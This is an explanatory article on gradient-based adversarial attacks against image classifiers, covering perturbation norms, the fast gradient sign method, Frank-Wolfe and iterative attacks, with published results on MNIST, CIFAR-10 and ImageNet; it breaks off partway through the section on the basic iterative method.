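# Gradient-based adversarial attacks that change every pixel of an image, and what they reveal about a classifier

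## Images, classifiers and the limits placed on an attacker

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The change can be so small that a person sees the same picture before and after. Gradient-based attacks compute the change from the network's derivatives, the same kind of quantity used to train it, and the best-known of these attacks change every pixel slightly.

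*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported such inputs for deep neural networks and named them adversarial examples. The researchers searched numerically for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification, and found one that was hard to see for every image they tried, on every network they studied. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Biggio and colleagues with finding the gradient approach independently in the same year, and traces attacks on spam filters, which were simpler classifiers, back to 2004.

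### From pixels to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with red, green and blue values at each pixel, is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Many networks for larger photographs take images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. One brightness level is then 1/255, so a change of 8/255 is eight levels.

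The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a second list of the same length, to the original image x. A dense perturbation has all or nearly all of its entries nonzero, while a sparse one changes only a few pixels.

Most experiments use one of three public datasets:

- MNIST, from LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 in grey, so 784 numbers.
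- CIFAR-10, from Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck.
- ImageNet usually means the 1,000-class set built for the annual contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe; it has over a million training photographs and 50,000 for validation.

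The network passes the list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest one. The loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the true class y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L = -\ln p_y$, which is zero when the network puts all its probability on the right class and grows without limit as that probability shrinks.

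Suppose a three-class network gives a picture of a cat the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ship. The probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the loss is about 0.14. If a perturbation changes the first two logits to 3.9 and 4.1, the network classifies the picture as a dog. The probability of cat falls to 0.44, that of dog rises to 0.54, and the loss rises to 0.82. The attacker's difficulty is finding a small change to the 3,072 pixel values that moves the logits this way.

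### The input gradient

The input gradient, $g = \nabla_x L$, is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value, with the weights held fixed. It has one entry per pixel value. For small changes it predicts the new loss:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta.$$

If one entry of g is 0.02, raising the corresponding image value by 8/255 adds about 0.0006 to the loss. If the entry is negative, the attacker should lower the value instead. The estimated change in loss is exact only in the limit of tiny changes, and it gets less accurate as δ grows.

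Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes all the entries of the gradient at once. A forward pass runs the image through the layers and keeps the intermediate values. The backward pass starts at the logits, where the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, with one subtracted for the true class. In the cat example, the derivatives are −0.13, 0.12 and 0.02. The backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer towards the input, multiplying the derivatives by each layer's weights and by the slope of the nonlinear function.

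At each layer, training also multiplies those derivatives by the layer's stored inputs to get the gradient on the weights. An attacker can skip this multiplication but must apply the chain rule one step further than training does, through the first layer's weights to the pixels.

*Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation* (Bu, 2022) reports that the forward pass, the chain of derivatives and the weight gradient each take about the same amount of computation. A training step needs all three, but an input gradient needs only the first two. Attack software often computed the weight gradient anyway and discarded it. When Bu turned that calculation off for a 50-step attack on 16 ImageNet images, the running time on one graphics card, modest even then, fell from 6.89 to 4.74 seconds, or about 6 milliseconds per image per gradient.

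The gradients with respect to the input and the weights share so much computation that the method in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) gets both from a single backward pass. With very large models, the backward pass can still account for most of the computation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces it with a linear formula, fitted in advance, that estimates the input gradient from the network's internal activations. For a one-step attack, this raised the number of successful attacks per unit of time by 532%, although a smaller share of attempts succeeded.

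The same algorithm computes both the input gradient and the gradient on the weights, so the two are easy to confuse. The gradient on the weights has one entry per weight, about 86 million for the largest image network that Bu timed. Training averages this gradient over many images and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and each step changes the model's behaviour on all images. The input gradient is computed for a single image, and the attacker uses it to change that image in a way that raises the loss, without changing the model.

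Input gradients can also show which pixels most influence a classifier. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, differentiated a single class's logit with respect to every pixel and ranked the pixels by the size of the derivative. The maps followed the object well enough that they used them in an object-locating contest, with no location labels in training. They got 46.4% of cases wrong, against 29.9% for the winner. When they generated images to represent a class, they used logits rather than probabilities, because a class's probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall. Attackers also choose between logits and probabilities, and many replace cross-entropy with a difference between two logits.

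### What the attacker knows and wants

All of this requires access to the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights and can compute the model's gradients. Under NIST's broader definition, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. At the other extreme, a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs.

Few real attackers have a copy of the model they want to fool, and some succeed without needing one. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, none of which requires a gradient.

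The better argument for the white-box assumption is that random testing can miss rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compare a system that fails one time in a billion with a system that never fails. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of telling them apart, whereas an attacker with full access can search for the failure. Carlini and colleagues also cite a principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack within some limit also withstands weaker attackers within that limit, but the reverse does not hold.

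Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) consider untargeted attacks weaker, because an attacker could run a targeted attack on every wrong class and keep the result closest to the original image. They therefore report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

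The distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks matters most on ImageNet, because of how its classes were chosen. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out that "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, that dog breeds make up more than a tenth of the dataset, and that between 15% and 21% of the validation images show objects from several classes. An untargeted attack that changes the label from "laptop" to "notebook" counts as a success, but it is weak evidence that something is wrong with the classifier. Changing the label to a randomly chosen class, such as "tiger", is far better evidence.

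### How large a change is

Without a limit on δ the exercise would be pointless, since an attacker could swap the cat for a photograph of a dog and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore cap the size of the perturbation, and they measure size with one of four norms. (The last is not a norm in the strict mathematical sense, but everyone calls it one.)

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}$$

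L∞ is the largest change to any single entry, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of entries changed. Carlini and Wagner count L0 in whole pixels, so a pixel with all three colours altered counts once. The budget ε is the size of the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

The choice of norm affects how many pixel values an attack changes. An L∞ budget doesn't limit that number, so an attacker may as well change them all. Under L0, each additional value changed uses up budget, however small the change. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes perturbations as going from sparse under L0 to increasingly dense under L1, L2 and L∞.

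Papers give budgets in different norms, and the figures differ widely. They are simple to convert when all n values change by the same amount c, because the L∞ size is then c, the L2 length is $c\sqrt{n}$ and the L1 size is $cn$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, so the L2 length is about $55.4c$.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 | 3,072 |
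| All 3,072 values by 2.3/255 | 0.009 | 0.50 | 27.7 | 3,072 |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ten values from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 10 |

An L2 budget of 0.5 thus allows a change of about 2.3 brightness levels to every value, or of half the full range to a single value. Neither this budget nor an L∞ budget of 8/255 contains the other, because the L∞ budget allows perturbations whose L2 length is more than three times 0.5, while the L2 budget allows a change to a single value about sixteen times larger than 8/255. A model that resists attacks within one budget may well fail against attacks within the other.

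The L2 length of a change also depends on the size of the image. On an ImageNet input of 150,528 values, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 12.2, and an L2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly changes each value by a third of one brightness level. Some papers remove this dependence by dividing the L2 length by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of values in the image. Szegedy and colleagues did so, and their figure of 0.058 for one small MNIST network corresponds to an L2 length of about 1.6.

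None of these norms measures what a person sees. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 change that nobody would notice. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" but defend it because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. This argument seems sound for showing that a model is fragile, but it gives much less reason to trust a model that passes.

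### The two problems that attacks solve

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, sort attacks into two families according to which quantity the attacker fixes and which one the attacker optimises. A fixed-budget attack makes the loss as large as possible within the budget:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

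A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, where C(x) is the class that the classifier assigns to x:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

For a targeted attack with target t, the attacker minimises the loss measured against t in the first problem and requires $C(x+\delta) = t$ in the second. The condition on $[0,1]^n$ keeps the result a valid image, so a value at 250 out of 255 can rise by only five levels, whatever the budget.

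In the first problem, the loss is a mostly reliable proxy for the attacker's goal, a wrong answer. A cross-entropy loss below ln 2, about 0.69, means that the true class has more than half the probability, so the answer is right. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10, about 2.30, means that the true class has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class must have more and the answer is wrong. Between those values, the answer can be right or wrong.

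If we know the exact distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example, we also know whether an ideal attacker would succeed at any given budget. For example, if that distance is 0.3, the attacker succeeds with a budget of 0.5 and fails with one of 0.2. Cinà and colleagues note that the median of these distances over a test set is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. Fixed-budget attacks don't provide these distances, but they also don't have to search for them. This makes them well suited to adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated against it during training.

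Nobody can solve either problem exactly for networks of useful size, except in special cases. The loss is a complicated function of thousands of variables with many local peaks, and an attack that climbs it may stop at a low one. An attack therefore gives only a one-sided bound. Finding an adversarial example at distance 0.3 proves that the nearest one is at most that far away, but if an attack finds nothing within 0.3, a better attack still might.

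## The one-step attack, and why it changes every pixel

In the simplest fixed-budget attack, the attacker treats the linear estimate of the loss, $L(x) + g \cdot \delta$, as exact, where g is the input gradient. L(x) is fixed, so the attacker chooses the δ within budget that maximizes $g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$. Under each norm, a formula gives this δ exactly, so the attack needs only one gradient computation and one step.

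### The best step under each norm

Take an image of only three values, with gradient g = (3, −1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.1.

Under L∞, each value may move by up to 0.1, however far the others move. The attacker therefore moves every value by the full 0.1, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. The step is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the loss rises by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45. In general, the step is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. A pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as the pixel that affects it most, because moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

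Under L1, the changes to all three values share one budget. Each unit of change adds 3 to the loss if made to the first value, 1 if made to the second and 0.5 if made to the third, so the attacker uses the whole budget on the first. The step is (0.1, 0, 0) and the loss rises by 0.30.

L2 also has a shared budget, but it limits the sum of the squared changes. A change of 0.01 uses a hundredth as much of the budget as a change of 0.1, so very small changes use almost none of it. The attacker therefore does best by changing every pixel in proportion to its gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$. Here $\|g\|_2 = \sqrt{10.25} \approx 3.20$, so the step is about (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) and the gain is 0.32.

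Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, cover all these cases with one formula. For a norm with exponent p, where p = 2 is the Euclidean length, the best step is

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1.$$

As p grows, the outer exponent shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches the sign step. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and every change except the one at the largest gradient entry shrinks towards zero. For any p above 1, though, every value with a nonzero gradient still changes. At p = 1.1, the exponent is 10, so a value with a third of the largest gradient changes by 1/59,049 of the largest change.

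Counting the changed values would classify that perturbation as dense, although nearly all of it is in one place. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, use a better measure, the effective support, which is $\|\delta\|_1^2 / \|\delta\|_2^2$. If k values change by equal amounts and the rest don't change, it equals k.

| Norm | Best step | Gain in loss | Values changed | Effective support |
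|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.450 | 3 | 3.0 |
| L2 | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) | 0.320 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Lp with p = 1.5 | (0.097, −0.011, 0.003) | 0.304 | 3 | 1.3 |
| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.300 | 1 | 1.0 |

These steps are older than adversarial examples. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) lists three standard optimisation methods as forms of steepest descent: sign descent under L∞, ordinary gradient descent under L2, and coordinate descent, which changes one variable at a time, under L1. An attacker increases the loss instead of decreasing it, but the steepest direction still depends on how we measure distance, and the gradient direction is steepest only under L2.

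In every row, the gain is the budget times a norm of the gradient. For the L∞ attack it is the gradient's L1 norm (4.5 in the example), for the L2 attack its L2 norm, and for the L1 attack its largest entry. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the L∞ and L2 steps fall short of the best perturbation by an error of order ε². Halving the budget therefore halves the gain but roughly quarters the error, so the guarantee is strong for tiny budgets but of little use for large ones.

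### Why equal budgets are not comparable

The L∞ attacker gains most in the table, but the comparison is unfair because the same numerical budget allows every perturbation under L∞ that it allows under L1 or L2, and others too. For example, a perturbation with an L1 size of 0.1 has an L2 length of at most 0.1 and no entry larger than 0.1 in magnitude.

The advantage is modest with three values, but it grows with the number of values in the image. Suppose all n entries of the gradient have the same size m. The three gains are then εmn under L∞, εm√n under L2 and εm under L1. For a CIFAR-10 image, n = 3,072, so their ratio is about 3,072 to 55 to 1.

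Researchers compensate by setting very different budgets for each norm. On CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) uses 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses nearly the same set, with 8/255 for L∞. These budgets still don't make the attacks equally strong. If every gradient entry had size m, the gains would be about 96m for L∞ (at 8/255), 28m for L2 and 12m for L1, although real gradients are uneven, which narrows the gap. There is no natural way to convert a budget in one norm into a budget in another, so a finding that L∞ attacks succeed more often than L1 attacks depends heavily on the budgets chosen.

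An L1 budget of 12 also rules out the one-pixel step, because no value can move by more than 1 within the valid range. Croce and Hein solved the L1 problem with this limit included. The best step moves the value with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the value with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. A random value can move by half the range on average, so a budget of 12 is enough to move about 24 values. The exact expectation for random images of roughly CIFAR-10 size is 24.7. That is under 1% of the image's values, so the step is still very sparse.

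### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the L∞ step as an attack in its own right and called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

Attack software usually clips the result so that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss against the chosen wrong class and subtracts the sign step instead of adding it. Both versions take one forward and one backward pass per image, while the numerical search used by Szegedy and colleagues took many.

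Under this formula, a pixel value stays the same only if its gradient is exactly zero, which is rare in a network with millions of weights, or if it is already at the end of its range and the step would push it outside.

Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at the method through an argument about linear models. Consider a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $s = w \cdot x$. An ordinary image file already discards any detail finer than one brightness level, and a sensible classifier should not care about changes of that size. But if the attacker shifts each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every term of the sum moves the same way, and the score shifts by

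$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n,$$

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The largest change to any one value stays at ε however big the image is, while the shift in the score grows with n.

Suppose m = 0.001 and each value changes by one brightness level, so ε = 1/255. Each value then contributes about 0.000004 to the score. The total is about 0.003 for the 784 values of an MNIST digit, 0.012 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and 0.59 for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet input.

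A shift of 0.59 changes the predicted class only if it exceeds the correct class's lead. The difference between two logits of a linear classifier is also a weighted sum, so the same formula applies to it. The cat picture in the earlier example had logits of 5 for cat and 3 for dog, a lead of 2. With these weights for the difference, changing every pixel by one brightness level would leave the prediction as cat, but four levels would shift the gap by 2.36 and change the prediction to dog. The calculation holds m fixed as n grows, though a model trained on larger images may well learn smaller weights.

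Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to the same easily computed perturbation as a linear model, because designers build them from units that behave linearly over much of their range to make training easier. The common guess at the time was nearly the reverse, that adversarial examples came from extreme nonlinearity. The success of FGSM supports the linear explanation but doesn't settle it, since following the gradient for a short distance also works on many curved functions. Testing directly how linear networks are requires other experiments.

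### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

For one kind of classifier FGSM involves no approximation at all. Logistic regression separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, with a single score $s = w \cdot x + b$ and the loss $\ln(1 + e^{-ys})$. Its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{y}{1 + e^{ys}}\, w.$$

The fraction $1/(1+e^{ys})$ is always positive, so the gradient has the same signs as −yw at every image. The loss is curved, but it rises whenever ys falls, and no perturbation within the budget can lower ys by more than $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The sign step lowers it by exactly that much, so it is the worst perturbation in the L∞ region. It is still the worst after clipping, because L∞ lets the attacker choose each value separately.

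So, ignoring clipping, a correctly classified image withstands every attack within the budget if and only if $ys > \varepsilon\|w\|_1$. One FGSM run therefore gives this model's true robust accuracy, which is the share of images that stay correct under the best possible attack, but it gives only an upper bound for a deep network.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. It misclassified 1.6% of the original test digits and 99% of them after FGSM with ε = 0.25. Apart from clipping, the attack adds the same pattern to every 3 and subtracts it from every 7. The researchers noted that a person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between the two digits. A change of 0.25 is 64 brightness levels, which anyone can see. They justify such a large change by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and that people can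 still read the altered digits easily.

The sign step is no longer exact when there are three or more classes and the attacker uses a single cross-entropy loss. That loss combines several scores, and usually no single perturbation aligns with the weights of all of them. For a linear classifier, the attacker can restore exactness by taking a separate sign step for each wrong class to raise that class's logit relative to the correct class's.

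### Results on the networks of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on a range of models, including maxout networks, which were a strong design at the time, and radial basis function (RBF) networks. An RBF network compares an image with stored templates and responds strongly only when the match is close.

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error on attacked images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
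| Single-layer softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed pixel values, which have a standard deviation of about 0.5, rather than to the usual scale from 0 to 1. The budget is therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation.

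When the maxout networks made mistakes, they assigned near certainty to the wrong digit. The RBF network also failed on more than half the images, but its average confidence fell from 60.6% on clean images to 1.2% on its mistakes, so a user could have rejected those answers. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions the researchers tried were hard to train.

The picture that made the method famous comes from the same paper. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after an FGSM step with ε = 0.007. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, repeats these figures in a caption. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to a single brightness level. One photograph is little evidence of how often a change of one level is enough to change the label.

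The attack's speed also made a defence practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of clean digits and FGSM digits, which they regenerated continually against the current weights. The network's error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in its mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped. The error under FGSM was 86.2% when the noise moved each pixel by +ε or −ε at random, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount within that range.

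These figures are history. The models are obsolete, and the MNIST budget is enormous by the standards of colour photographs.

### Where one step fails

More recent networks show the limits of the method. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) ran FGSM as a baseline on three undefended models, two of them on CIFAR-10.

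| Model | Clean accuracy | ε = 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, a convolutional network | 94.37% | 50.72% | 41.54% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| Vision transformer | 97.28% | 22.58% | 15.98% | 13.24% | 12.67% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, FGSM leaves half of the ResNet's answers correct. Against the transformer, doubling the budget from 32/255 to 64/255 improves the attack by barely half a percentage point. The third model was a ten-class logistic regression on MNIST. Its accuracy fell from 92.68% to 16.62% at ε = 0.05, to 0.44% at 0.1 and to zero at 0.5, as the theory for linear models would suggest.

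FGSM's weakness is much clearer in targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested it on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. For each image they searched over ε and counted a success if any value worked, however large. Untargeted FGSM succeeded on every image, at an average ε of 0.004, about one brightness level. Targeted FGSM succeeded 2% of the time with a random target class and never with the hardest targets. The pattern was similar but milder on the smaller datasets. FGSM succeeded with random targets 42% of the time on MNIST and 51% on CIFAR-10, and with the hardest targets 0% and 1% of the time.

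FGSM rarely reaches a chosen target class, even when every ε is tried, because it computes only one direction. Changing ε just moves the image along that line (apart from clipping). Almost any line out of the correct class soon enters some other class, which is enough for an untargeted attack, but it is unlikely to pass through one particular class out of 999. An iterative attack, which recomputes the gradient after each small step, hit random targets 99% of the time with an average largest change of only 0.01, so the targets were within reach.

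Recomputing helps because the gradient changes along the way. A made-up example with two pixels shows how. Let the loss rise by

$$2\delta_1 + \delta_2 - 30\,\delta_1\delta_2.$$

The gradient at the original image is (2, 1), so FGSM raises both pixels. With ε = 0.01 this is the best move, because the linear estimate of the gain is 0.03 and the product term subtracts only 0.003. With ε = 0.1 the linear estimate is 0.3, but the product term cancels all of it. The error is of order ε², so it grows a hundredfold when the budget grows tenfold. The best move at this larger budget is to raise the first pixel and lower the second, for a gain of 0.4. An attacker who raised the first pixel by 0.1 and then recomputed the gradient would find that its second entry had changed from 1 to −2.

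A dense step is especially prone to this problem because FGSM chooses each pixel's direction as if the others would stay fixed, then changes them all. In an image with 150,528 values, even weak interactions between pairs can add up and reverse the sign of a pixel's gradient.

Carlini and Wagner also measured how much the gradient can grow. For one of the loss functions they tried, its size averaged about one millionth near the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so growth alone would not harm it. But when the gradient changes about 500,000-fold over a barely visible distance, its initial value is a poor basis for predicting the loss at the far end. Maini and colleagues note that small initial gradients are also why attackers fix the length of a step in advance instead of making it proportional to the gradient.

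### Norm, algorithm or model

The best single step is dense under the L∞ or L2 norm and sparse under the L1 norm, whatever the network has learned. Korotkova and Katrutsa found that FGSM altered an average of 3,071.9 out of 3,072 values for the ResNet and all 150,528 for the transformer, which took enlarged CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST it altered only 476 of 784. Clipping may account for the difference, because most of an MNIST image is pure black and a black pixel can't get any darker.

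Attacks with several steps are less predictable, because the algorithm also affects the result. The Frank-Wolfe attacks that Korotkova and Katrutsa studied make a good test case. Most iterative attacks take a step, which may leave the allowed region, and then move the result back inside. A Frank-Wolfe attack never leaves. At each iteration it computes the best perturbation v in the entire region for the current linear estimate of the loss, using the same formulas as for the one-step attack, and then moves part of the way towards it:

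$$\delta_{k+1} = (1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k + \gamma_k\, v, \qquad \gamma_k = \frac{2}{k+2}.$$

A weighted average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed, so the result needs no correction. The first step has γ = 1 and moves straight to v, so under L∞ one iteration of Frank-Wolfe is FGSM. Under L1, v changes a single value, so after k iterations at most k values have changed. On the ResNet, Korotkova and Katrutsa counted an average of 2.78 changed values after ten iterations, so the attack kept changing the same few values.

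They also ran projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard step-and-return method, on the same network under the same L1 budgets. PGD changed about 2,957 of the 3,072 values, while Frank-Wolfe changed three. This is probably because PGD took sign steps, which move all values by the same amount. Returning to the L1 region then shrinks each change equally, so all of them become tiny but none drops to zero. The dense perturbations were also nearly useless, leaving accuracy at 94.19% even at the largest budget, compared with 92.08% for Frank-Wolfe. More elaborate variants of Frank-Wolfe, including one with momentum, did no better than the plain version.

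These results don't show that sparse attacks are weak, because the paper's tables compare FGSM with the L1 attacks at the same numerical budget of 8/255. That budget lets FGSM change every value in the image by up to eight brightness levels, but limits the L1 attacks to eight levels in total across the image. The customary L1 budget of 12 is about 380 times larger.

Changing a few pixels is evidently enough to fool a classifier if each can change by a large amount, though the altered pixels are easy to spot. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein introduced CornerSearch, which looks for the fewest pixels whose change alters the classifier's answer and lets each take any extreme colour. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 99.56% of images and changed a median of two pixels. On a reduced version of ImageNet it succeeded on 93% of images and changed a median of 50 pixels.

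Algorithms also explain some odd results for norms between L1 and L2. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) attacked convolutional networks and transformers on four datasets, using values of p from 1 to 2. For each combination, they set the budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean value, which avoids having to compare budgets across norms. Two standard measures of sparsity peaked near p = 1.3, whereas the one-step formula suggests that perturbations should become steadily more concentrated as p falls to 1.

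Duhme and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change of method. They used a Frank-Wolfe attack for every p above 1 and an adaptive form of PGD, designed by Croce and Hein, at p = 1. The norm hardly changes between p = 1 and p = 1.01, yet on most models the Frank-Wolfe attack altered fewer pixels than PGD did. This is unsurprising, because Croce and Hein's attack starts with steps that change a fifth of all values, about 614 on CIFAR-10. The theoretically best steps, of around 25 values, would make too little progress in a limited number of iterations. Later steps are sparser. But the change of method can't fully explain the results, because on adversarially trained models sparsity was higher at about p = 1.3 than at 1.01, and both values used the same Frank-Wolfe attack.

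Shirian and colleagues tested how much concentration an L1 attack needs by keeping the L1 budget fixed and capping how far any single value could move. They ran three existing attacks on ordinary models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. In all 18 combinations, a cap of 32/255 or tighter preserved at least 95% of the original success rate, with a median of 97%. At the chosen caps, the largest change typically fell by 80% and the effective support nearly tripled.

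The study's sharpest comparison used capped and uncapped perturbations with the same total change (L1 size) on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Both kinds fooled the network. The capped ones had a median effective support of about 1,770 values, against 215 for the uncapped ones, and their largest change was 0.016, or four brightness levels, against 0.46. But 1,770 values is little more than 1% of the image, so the capped perturbations are spread out only relative to the uncapped ones. Because brightness changes in whole levels, the L1 budget of 20 used on ImageNet allows changes to at most 5,100 of the 150,528 values.

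The attacker has to account for the cap from the start. When Shirian and colleagues reduced the large changes in finished perturbations on CIFAR-10, one attack kept a success rate of 46.7% and another kept 3.8%. When the same attacks worked within the cap throughout, both reached about 92%. The original perturbations depended on their large changes, so the attacks had to find different perturbations to reach that rate within the cap.

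For an undefended network, both concentrated and spread-out adversarial perturbations exist near the same image, and the choice of norm and algorithm determines which kind an attack finds. FGSM changes every pixel because of its L∞ budget, so the fact that every pixel changes is not evidence that the network depends on every pixel.

Once a model has been adversarially trained, the kind of change that fools it depends on the training. Duhme and colleagues found that attacks with p near 1 had to alter a large share of the pixels to fool vision transformers, and almost the whole image after adversarial training against perturbations with p between 1 and 2. Shirian and colleagues tested two transformers trained against L∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. On both, every cap they tried on the change to each value reduced the strongest attack's success by more than 5%, so that attack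 needed large changes to individual values. Models trained against concentrated changes were thus easier to fool with widespread ones, while models trained against small changes everywhere were easier to fool with a few large ones. Four models and two attacks are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and a cap of 32/255 still barely reduced the attack's success on a network that Croce and Hein had trained against L1 attacks.

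## Many small steps within a fixed limit

The simplest attack that recomputes the gradient as it goes is the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in a paper better known for its photographs of printed adversarial images:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. Each update is a small FGSM step, so many papers call the method I-FGSM.

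*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the step size as α = ε/T, where ε is the limit and T is the number of steps. With ten steps and a limit of eight brightness levels, each step changes a pixel value by 0.8 of a level, so no value can exceed the limit. But a value reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps. If one step goes the other way, the value ends up 6.4 levels from where it started.

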